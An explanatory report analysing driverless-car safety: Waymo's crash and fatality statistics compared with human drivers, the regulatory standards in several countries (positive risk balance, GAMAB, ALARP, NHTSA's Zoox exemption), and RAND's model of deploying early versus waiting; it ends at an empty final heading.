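Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a car travelling at about 95 mph (Humanoid Liability) hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove off, Boing Boing (2025) reports. In August 2026 a pedestrian in Dallas died after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a review by the law firm Reyes Law, also counts three fatal crashes up to that month and finds no record establishing that a Waymo had caused a death.

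These deaths belong in the comparison even though other people seem to have caused them, because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault, such as those hit while waiting at a red light. Excluding such crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favour.

The Dallas crash isn't counted here because it happened after the September figures end, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas they cover. That leaves two fatal crashes in 271 million miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about six would be expected, and a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The best single estimate is therefore that Waymo's cars are in a third as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to about 20% more. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately.

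Waymo's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so it should be compared with the number of fatal crashes each human-driven car is in. The national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is misleading here because it counts deaths across all traffic, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. At the national rate, we would expect only three deaths over this distance, which would make Waymo's two look like almost no improvement. The IIHS rate is about twice the national one, partly because of this difference in counting and partly because it leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

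Deaths are probably lower too, because serious injuries and deaths mostly have the same causes, such as speed, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so the two fatal crashes are probably two of its three serious ones. Among human drivers, the share is closer to one in ten. With only three crashes, the difference may be chance. Waymo's cars may also avoid most of the crashes a careful driver can avoid, which would leave mainly the violent ones that other people cause. In that case, deaths would fall by less than 95%.

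### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's figures depend on an estimate of what human drivers would have done, and that estimate matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for unreported injuries, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the gap arises mainly because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo used the county and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice seems better in principle, because its cars replace driving on those crowded streets, but the adjustment is very large. With the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported injuries, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64%.

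The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and the share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the correction.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol's share of US fatal crashes at 41%. If the share is the same for serious crashes, and none of those would happen with sober drivers, then sober humans would have had about 34 serious crashes over Waymo's distance instead of 58. If Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes is also too high, by the same factor as its geographical adjustment for injuries, the number falls to about 20, which is still more than six times Waymo's three. The result for deaths is much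 more fragile. Removing 41% of the six expected fatal crashes leaves about 3.5, and a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes nearly a third of the time.

Waymo's vehicles are newer than most, but their age explains very little of their advantage over human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

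Empty cars make a bigger difference. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo had passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury instead of 21, and Waymo's rate for such crashes would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result.

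Empty miles also matter for a different reason. People want trips, and a robotaxi has to drive to each passenger. If half of a fleet's miles were empty, a 68% cut in crashes per mile would be only a 36% cut per mile of passenger travel. (Human-driven taxis also travel without passengers, so the fair comparison for someone who would otherwise take a cab is less harsh.)

The most serious gap in the IIHS comparison may be that it does not adjust for speed limits, because nobody has published how many miles each group drove at each limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with at least a fifth of the human ones. This difference probably makes human drivers look worse on deaths in particular, since crashes on fast roads kill more often.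 On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, which suggests that Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher.

Waymo reports the mileage itself, and no federal rule requires it to. A modest error would hardly matter, because Waymo would have to overstate its mileage about threefold to cancel out a 68% reduction. Selection bias is a greater concern, because companies can choose whether to publish their mileage, and those with poor records have an incentive not to.

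Finally, the comparison omits some harm that Waymo's cars help to cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not ready to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Another driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash does not count in Waymo's comparison. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but driverless cars may stop in bad places more often than people do. Both comparisons also exclude freeway driving, so a fleet that looks excellent on city streets could still have serious trouble on freeways, as Waymo's closed-lane recall suggests.

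### Why Waymo's record does not cover other fleets

Some crash reports from Waymo's competitors are public, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage data, nobody outside those companies can work out how often their cars crash.

Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. That could reflect safe driving or very little driving. Tesla removes crash descriptions from its public reports, so nobody outside the company can classify its crashes the way IIHS classified Waymo's. Over roughly the same months, Zoox, which operates in Las Vegas, reported five injury crashes, some with a safety driver on board. May Mobility, a smaller shuttle company, reported two. In one, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering.

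Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven 118 million miles without a driver, more than twice the distance in the IIHS study. Researchers could learn a good deal about injuries from that much driving if they had crash reports, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data for these cars. Understanding AI quotes Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, as saying that censors also remove the public's posts about the cars' failures. One failure that did become known abroad happened in early April, when Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

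Waymo's results show that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver, but not that another company's car is. The companies use different sensors and software, and they decide differently where to drive and when to call a remote worker. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to carry passengers in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for a call to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, these percentages don't show which company's cars crashed more often, but they give no reason to rate the two companies the same.

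Predicting Waymo's own future safety raises a milder version of the problem. Its crash rates stayed low in Atlanta, where roads and traffic differed from those in its earlier cities, which is some reason to expect good results in the next warm American city. They provide little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the cities in the comparison gets much of it. The record also combines many software releases, and a new release can add a fault, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

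### Testing a car before it carries passengers

A new company won't have driven 271 million miles, so a regulator needs some way to test its cars first. One option is to simulate how they would have handled past accidents. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. The Waymo avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging for the kinds of crash that people have, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains none.

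Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Michigan, propose a two-part safety test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. An outside body could run it without seeing the company's software. The first part resembles a driving test. The car has to handle set situations, such as following another vehicle or reacting when one cuts in, at several levels of danger, and it passes or fails each run. They include ordinary situations because, according to research they cite, over 90% of driverless cars' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

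The second part estimates a crash rate. The researchers build a simulation of normal traffic from recordings of real driving and test the car in it. Crashes would be nearly as rare there as on the road, so they make dangerous behaviour by other drivers more frequent and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. If a situation has probability *p* in real traffic and *q* in the altered simulation, each crash it leads to counts as *p*/*q* of a crash.

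Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million, and that a test car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The car's true crash rate from this cause is one in 100 million trips. A simulation that copied real traffic would need about 10 billion trips to produce 100 crashes. If the testers make the dangerous cut-in happen on one trip in ten, they need only about 100,000 trips. They then count each crash as 0.00001 of a crash (one in a million divided by one in ten). The total is 0.001 crashes in 100,000 trips, which equals the true rate of one in 100 million.

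This avoids the problem Kalra and Paddock identified, but only for situations that the simulation contains. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as simulated ones, the estimate for that cause will be ten times too low, however many trips the testers run. If nobody has thought to include a city-wide power cut, weighting can't account for it. The method also assumes that the car's equipment works properly, so a regulator would need separate tests for failed sensors and software faults.

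The Michigan researchers could check how far to trust such a test by running it on a Waymo, predicting the car's rate of injury crashes in, say, Phoenix, and comparing the prediction with the 0.56 per million miles that Waymo has measured there. If the prediction were wrong by a factor of three, a regulator would have little reason to rely on the same simulation for a new company's cars, and even less reason to rely on its estimate of deaths.

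## How safe must a system be before regulators allow it?

A regulator who could predict a new car's crash rate exactly would still have to decide what rate to allow. Countries use different tests for this, some older than driverless cars, and a car can pass one test but fail another. One test compares the car with the average driver, another with an existing transport system, and a third with the same car after one more safety improvement.

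### Better than human drivers

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call the test positive risk balance. The commission accepted that some accidents are technically unavoidable, but did not consider them a reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance was positive.

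The taxi fleet in the city's ledger passes the test of positive risk balance, because it would cause 0.6 deaths a year where average drivers would cause 1.2. It also passes against sober drivers, who would cause 0.8, although its net benefit in that comparison was minus $11.4 million. The test covers only physical harm, so blocked streets and lost jobs don't affect the result. A city still needs the full ledger to judge whether the taxis are worth having.

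The test also sets no margin. A fleet that would cause 1.19 deaths passes, and so does one that would cause 0.1. Nobody can measure death rates precisely enough to confirm that a fleet is just under the limit, so a regulator has to either require a clear margin or accept a fair chance of being wrong.

French railway engineers use a similar rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". A new system must be at least as safe as an existing one that provides a comparable service. Because the rule compares overall safety, designers can accept more of one risk if they reduce another enough. For example, a driverless metro whose doors trap more passengers could still meet the rule if platform screens keep enough people from falling onto the track.

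Because GAMAB compares a new system with an existing one, the standard rises as technology improves. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars had about a fifth of the human rate of non-fatal injury crashes. A newcomer with half the human rate would pass the German test easily, but its rate would be more than two and a half times Waymo's, so it would fail GAMAB if Waymo counts as the existing system. That seems right where both companies want to serve the same streets. But in a town that Waymo doesn't serve, refusing the newcomer would leave people with human drivers, who have twice the newcomer's rate of these crashes.

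### Everything reasonably practicable

Under Britain's main test for industrial risk, an operator can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling on the death of a miner when part of an underground roadway gave way. An operator who has taken every precaution the test requires has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

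The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates British workplaces, combines this rule with two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Most arguments about further precautions concern risks between these limits.

HSE did not design these limits for traffic. Road crashes kill about one person in 40,000 each year in Britain, which is between the two limits, but they killed roughly one in 9,000 in the United States in 2024, which is above the upper limit. Applied literally, the upper limit would rule out American driving as it is now, so it gives little guidance on what should replace that driving.

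In the city's fleet, someone who rode 5,000 miles a year would run a yearly risk of at most one in 33,000, even if riders suffered all the deaths. That is in the middle range. Now suppose that a heat-sensing camera would prevent a tenth of the fleet's deaths and injuries, mostly by detecting people in the dark. Over a car's five-year life, the cameras would prevent 0.3 deaths and 20 injuries across the 2,000 taxis. At the ledger's values, the benefit is

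0.3 × $13.7 million + 20 × $150,000 = $7.1 million

An ordinary benefit-cost test would require the cameras only if they cost less than that. Under ALARP, the regulator first multiplies the benefit by a gross-disproportion factor. HSE has no fixed formula, but its guidance mentions factors from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which ran from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones. The table shows the result for four camera prices. (Discounting at 7% would cut the benefit to $5.8 million but change none of the answers.)

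| Price per car | Cost for the fleet | Cost ÷ benefit | Required by benefit-cost test? | Required by ALARP, factor of 3? | Required by ALARP, factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $5 million | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5,000 | $10 million | 1.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $15,000 | $30 million | 4.2 | No | No | Yes |
| $40,000 | $80 million | 11.3 | No | No | No |

If the camera costs $5,000, a fleet without it passes positive risk balance because it already halves deaths, but it fails ALARP with a factor of 3. ALARP requires the company to reduce risk further where it reasonably can, even if its cars are safer than human drivers.

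The factor is hard to reconcile with benefit-cost analysis, because at $5,000 the company spends $10 million to produce $7.1 million of benefit. One argument for the factor is that the company decides how much to spend while other people bear the risk. Another is that risk estimates are often too low, as the FAA's was for the 737 MAX. The second argument seems stronger, but it supports a large factor only where the evidence is poor.

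An expensive precaution could increase deaths if it raised fares and sent riders back to human drivers. With the camera, the fleet would cause 0.54 deaths a year instead of 0.6, but that gain would disappear if about 9% of the fleet's mileage went back to average drivers. The camera alone is unlikely to have this effect because, at $5,000 a car, it adds only two cents a mile, but a long list of such requirements could.

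ALARP can also be the weaker test. Suppose a fleet would cause 1.3 deaths a year, slightly more than average drivers would, and nobody can find an affordable way to improve it. It could pass ALARP, because the company has done everything reasonable, but it fails positive risk balance. A regulator would do better to apply both tests, refusing any fleet that is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces and then asking the companies behind the other fleets what more they could reasonably do.

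### Safer overall, worse beside a school bus

All these tests can miss a system that does well on average but badly in one situation. Suppose human drivers would cause 1.2 deaths a year in the city, including 0.01 from passing a stopped school bus and hitting a child getting off. The driverless fleet causes half as many deaths in total, but 0.05 a year in this situation, five times as many as human drivers would.

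This fleet would fail a per-situation standard, because any competent driver knows to stop for a school bus. Such failures matter beyond the 0.05 deaths because a car that can't recognise a bus's flashing lights may also misread a police officer's hand signal. An elementary mistake therefore suggests that the average could be wrong. It also matters that the extra risk falls on children who may never ride in the taxis.

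But a regulator who refused every fleet that was worse than human drivers at anything would probably refuse them all, including ones that would save many lives. It would usually be better to keep the cars out of situations they handle badly. Barring the taxis from school routes at pick-up time would remove most of the risk to the children and keep nearly all the other benefits.

NHTSA already enforces something like a per-situation standard after cars are on the road. On 8 July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote an open letter to developers about driverless cars that had obstructed police and other emergency workers. He called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A low crash rate would not resolve that complaint. After the letter, Zoox recalled its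 whole fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, Carrier Management (2026) reports.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines an average standard with one based on good driving. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without the cars. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*.

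The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied to their consultation agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put the government's draft statement out for comment on 17 June 2026, and the draft makes a competent and careful driver the minimum standard. The government's consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. When it opened, the government had not listed any vehicle as automated (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

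Whether a fleet counts as safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. In the invented city, a fleet that caused one death a year would be safer than average drivers, who cause 1.2, but more dangerous than sober ones, who cause 0.8. Under the draft, a company that compares its cars with people should use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the rules.

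Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour. Cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond safely to the emergency services. They should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a fleet that is much worse for cyclists would be unacceptable even if it improved safety overall. An examiner can test such behaviour before a car has driven millions of miles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, based on a model driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

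Even if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together may be less safe than such drivers, contrary to the Department's reasoning. In the San Francisco power cut, each Waymo behaved carefully, but the fleet still blocked streets. An examiner can also test only a sample of situations. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the government to report every year on how the cars have performed.

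Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The Department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that a stricter one would probably delay the cars and their benefits. But a regulator could set a measurable higher standard, such as half as many injury crashes as careful drivers have.

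### Why not set a number?

The Department considered and rejected a numerical target. For some years, British trials will be too small to show whether a company has met one. Accident rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation for putting them on the market. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, well below the US rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. By their method, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the criterion. Waymo's 271 million miles would not be enough, even if nobody had died. A company seeking approval therefore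 has to rely mostly on simulation and engineering arguments, and the criterion serves mainly as a target.

As adopted in 2022, the EU regulation covered only production runs of up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. That cap limits the harm if an approval turns out to be a mistake.

The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, part of a set of rules that many countries use to approve vehicles, compares the automated car with a model of a competent and careful human driver. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver could avoid the crash, the automated car must avoid it too. This gives regulators a testable definition of "competent and careful", but only for the few situations that have a model.

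A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. The text that the Department for Transport quoted in June 2026 calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer would need a safety management system, reports on how its cars perform in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk). At the time, the Department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft statement goes no higher than "careful and competent" partly because Britain wants to match the regulation.

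### What NHTSA decided about Zoox

The United States has no equivalent approval for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. Most American robotaxis are ordinary cars with added sensors, so they meet the standards and need no permission from NHTSA. Amazon's Zoox needed permission because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

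Zoox applied in August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, brakes, rear visibility and crash protection. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) sets out the legal test, which required the agency to find that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied, and that an exemption would be in the public interest. NHTSA granted the exemption at the end of July, and it lasts until 31 July 2028. It was the first such exemption for a vehicle that carries passengers.

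Unlike the German and French tests, "overall" safety here compares one vehicle with another. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of stopping distance. The brake standard requires a pedal so that a driver can stop the car. If software applies the brakes, NHTSA can ask whether the car stops in as short a distance without a pedal. The agency reasoned similarly in 2020, when it exempted a delivery robot made by Nuro. NHTSA (2020) considered the changes to the robot's mirrors, windscreen and rear camera separately and found that none would make it less safe.

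Neither comparison covers how well the software drives. In the Zoox decision, NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver, and that the agency "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. Its finding of equivalent safety therefore doesn't mean that Zoox's vehicles crash no more often than human drivers do.

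NHTSA's reading of the law has some merit. If Zoox put the same software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals, it would need no exemption, so it would be odd for the missing pedals to trigger a driving test that Waymo never had to take. But missing controls matter when the software fails, and comparing stopping distances doesn't account for that. During the San Francisco power cut, people could get into stranded Waymos and drive them away, which nobody can do with a stalled Zoox.

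Cathy Chase, who leads the campaign group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. That is wrong about Waymo, which has a strong safety record, but it is a fair description of Zoox's public record.

### The conditions

NHTSA dealt with the driving mainly through conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main ones:

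- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must report crashes within set periods, with video and police reports, and send monthly figures on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- NHTSA can change or withdraw the permission, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

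The remote assistants must also be in the United States. Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and may not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA will set the details in what it calls Operational Authorizations, which it can widen as the technology improves.

TTD, a federation of American transport unions, had asked NHTSA to go further by approving any change to the vehicles' operating conditions in advance and requiring data on every significant departure from expected performance, including vehicles that cluster together or lose their connection. The unions have jobs to protect, but these requests are sensible. After San Francisco, a regulator should want to know about a cluster of stopped vehicles even if none of them has crashed.

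The power to stop every vehicle is probably the most valuable condition, because a shared software fault can affect the whole fleet at once. An emergency stop should bring the vehicles to the kerb, because stopping them wherever they are could block streets and trap passengers.

The cap on vehicle numbers protects the public less than it appears to. The exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, the legal maximum, so Zoox could have 5,000, more than the 4,488 in Waymo's November recall. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, as in the city's ledger, they would cover 250 million miles a year. Even if they were as safe as human drivers in the IIHS study, they would have between five and six fatal crashes a year.

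NHTSA could have learned a good deal from a smaller first step. At the same rate of use, 500 vehicles would cover 25 million miles in one year. They would have about 37 non-fatal injury crashes at the human rate and about 18 at half that rate. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. NHTSA could still use its authorizations to expand the fleet in steps like this, provided that it collects mileage along with the crash reports. If it published both, other people could check the result.

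### Federal standards still to come

NHTSA has begun work on standards for how automated vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project with an engineering consortium to gather data for the first standards. Morrison expects to have standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, but a three-year project begun in July 2026 would finish about six months after that. American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so NHTSA can't just copy the phrase "careful and competent". It will probably need fixed tests with measurable results, like the UN's model driver.

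Congress has considered a different approach for trucks and buses. A House committee's draft bill of May 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case showing that their automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. That would put something close to positive risk balance into federal law, but the effort seems to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson.

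Meanwhile, NHTSA is rewriting the older standards that assume a human driver, including all eight in the Zoox case. Once it finishes, a company could build a vehicle without a steering wheel and certify it without asking for an exemption. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also has no manual controls, and according to Axios it is now unlikely to. NHTSA attached its conditions on Zoox to the exemption, so if the old standards change before the new driving standards are ready, later vehicles could reach the road without the monthly reports, the weather limits or the emergency stop order. NHTSA would then have to rely on investigations and recalls after something had gone wrong.

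## Does it save more lives to deploy early or to wait?

Cars take longer to meet a strict safety standard than a lenient one, and human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. In 2017, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how that delay would affect the number of road deaths. They compared a policy that allows automated cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths under any of the conditions it explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is a good argument against waiting for decades, but a much weaker one against waiting a year or two for better evidence.

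### How the model works

The core of the model is one multiplication for each year:

lives saved = deaths without automated cars × their share of travel × how much safer they are

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die in crashes without automated cars, and that automated cars do 1% of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers. They save 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 40 lives that year. Once they do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer, they save 28,800 a year. The total number of lives saved therefore depends far more on how soon the cars spread and improve than on how safe they are in their first year.

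The model's user supplies a guess about how each quantity changes over time. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists further inputs, including growth in travel, safety improvements in ordinary cars, and whether owners can upgrade older automated cars. Kalra and Groves don't claim to predict any of these.

Deploying early saved more lives in the long term than waiting in all 500 modeled scenarios. It also did so in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

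RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail. The last row of the table comes from a simplified version, which assumes 40,000 deaths every year and straight-line growth in the cars' safety and share of travel.

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
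| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070, RAND | 1.1 million | 580,000 |
| Lives saved by 2070, simplified | 840,000 | 432,000 |

The simplified totals are lower, probably because RAND's baseline deaths rise as Americans travel more, but in both versions the early start saves about 1.9 times as many lives. Most of this advantage comes later, since only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives in the simplified version are saved before 2035. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than people at first, but still 90% safer by 2035, the total would fall only to 834,000. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already suggested that cars "not quite there" might save more lives if early use helped developers improve them quickly.

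The launch date matters so much because buyers take decades to replace their cars. If engineers could make autonomous cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, a launch that year would save as many lives as the early launch only if the cars reached 80% of travel in about 12 years. RAND assumed this would take 40 years after the early launch.

Improvement matters just as much. If the early cars spread on schedule but stayed 10% safer, they would save only 96,000 lives by 2070.

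### Does improvement need millions of cars?

Kalra and Groves argued that the software improves as the cars encounter more roads, weather and situations, so small test fleets with safety drivers would improve it slowly. They thought waiting could save nearly as many lives as deploying early only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that it was more plausible than they thought. Waymo's cars do less than 0.01% of American driving, yet by the company's own count they have had over 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. In RAND's early-deployment scenario, cars become that safe only after 15 years on sale to the public. A few thousand cars in warm cities were evidently enough for Waymo to learn most of what matters for driving there, though not for driving in snow. The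 evidence on deaths is still thin.

Waymo did need some driving on public roads. Its engineers could simulate a dark traffic signal, but the backlog of requests from its cars that jammed San Francisco arose because hundreds of them met dark signals at once. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* argues more generally that nobody yet knows how large numbers of Waymos will handle problems that small numbers haven't encountered.

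More driving doesn't guarantee improvement either. RAND noted in 2016 that companies may have an incentive to make cars only as safe as the rules require. A new release can also make a fleet worse, as Waymo's did with school buses. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, therefore suggests that companies "reset the odometer" on their safety data after a major update (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). That seems too strict if it means discarding the old record entirely, since most releases change only part of the software. But older miles should count for less.

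Kalra compared early automated cars to teenage drivers and asked whether to allow the cars on the road or wait until they drive like professionals. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers a city where every car drives like an 18-year-old. Society tolerates young drivers partly because they are a small share of the traffic and mature within a few years. An automated fleet could become most of a city's traffic and never mature. If the fleet had no specific defect, a regulator would have nothing to recall.

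### Could anyone tell that a car was 10% safer?

RAND's lenient policy requires a regulator to know when autonomous cars have become 10% safer than human drivers, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to find out. If human drivers have fatal crashes at the rate in the insurers' study, a fleet whose rate was 10% lower would need to drive about 12 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower at all. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 60 years.

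Police-reportable crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so the same test on them would need only about 67 million miles, or four months. A regulator could use that test and assume that deaths fall along with crashes, but a 10% reduction is too small to support that assumption, because a fleet with 10% fewer crashes could easily have more fatal ones. That is much less likely for a fleet with 80% fewer crashes.

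### Extra travel

Extra driving can cancel a safety gain, as Zipper warns. If cars were 10% safer per mile, about 11% more driving would be enough to cancel the benefit. Kalra and Groves's model accounts for extra travel, which matters much less once the cars are 90% safer.

Robotaxis must be safer per mile than the privately owned cars in RAND's two futures to provide the same benefit, because they drive many miles empty. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. At that share, a robotaxi that is 10% safer per mile has 80% more crashes per passenger mile than a private car driven by its owner. A launch standard of 10% would therefore be too weak for most robotaxis, even if it suited cars that people buy.

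Koopman would judge self-driving cars by deaths per person rather than per mile, so that extra travel counts against them. One reader objected that people value the trips they could not otherwise take, and that society wouldn't accept a 40 mph limit on interstate highways just because it would reduce crashes. This is a fair objection to using deaths as the only measure, but it doesn't show that the cars save lives.

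### What a backlash would cost

Kalra said the right point to launch was probably "somewhere in between" cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. She did not recommend launching at 10%, and she warned that a major backlash after one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life.

The simplified model gives a rough idea of how the risk of a ban affects the choice. Suppose an early start carries a 20% chance that a crash in 2025 leads to a 20-year ban, after which nearly perfect cars spread as they do in the late-start scenario. A ban would cut the lives saved by 2070 from 840,000 to about 300,000, so the expected number is 732,000, still far more than the 432,000 from waiting until 2040. Now suppose that two more years of testing would halve the chance of a ban. The delay alone would mean about 58,000 fewer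 lives saved by 2070, but the expected number rises to 734,000, slightly more than from starting at once. These probabilities are invented, but Cruise's collapse after one pedestrian crash suggests that a company can quickly lose its permission to operate. Waymo, however, kept operating.

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, the delivery-robot company, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. It said neither the spouse nor those companies had influenced the report, and that it had funded the work from its own income and its supporters' gifts. The connection is a reason to look closely at the choice of scenarios, but it casts little doubt on the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat with different inputs.

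### What happened instead

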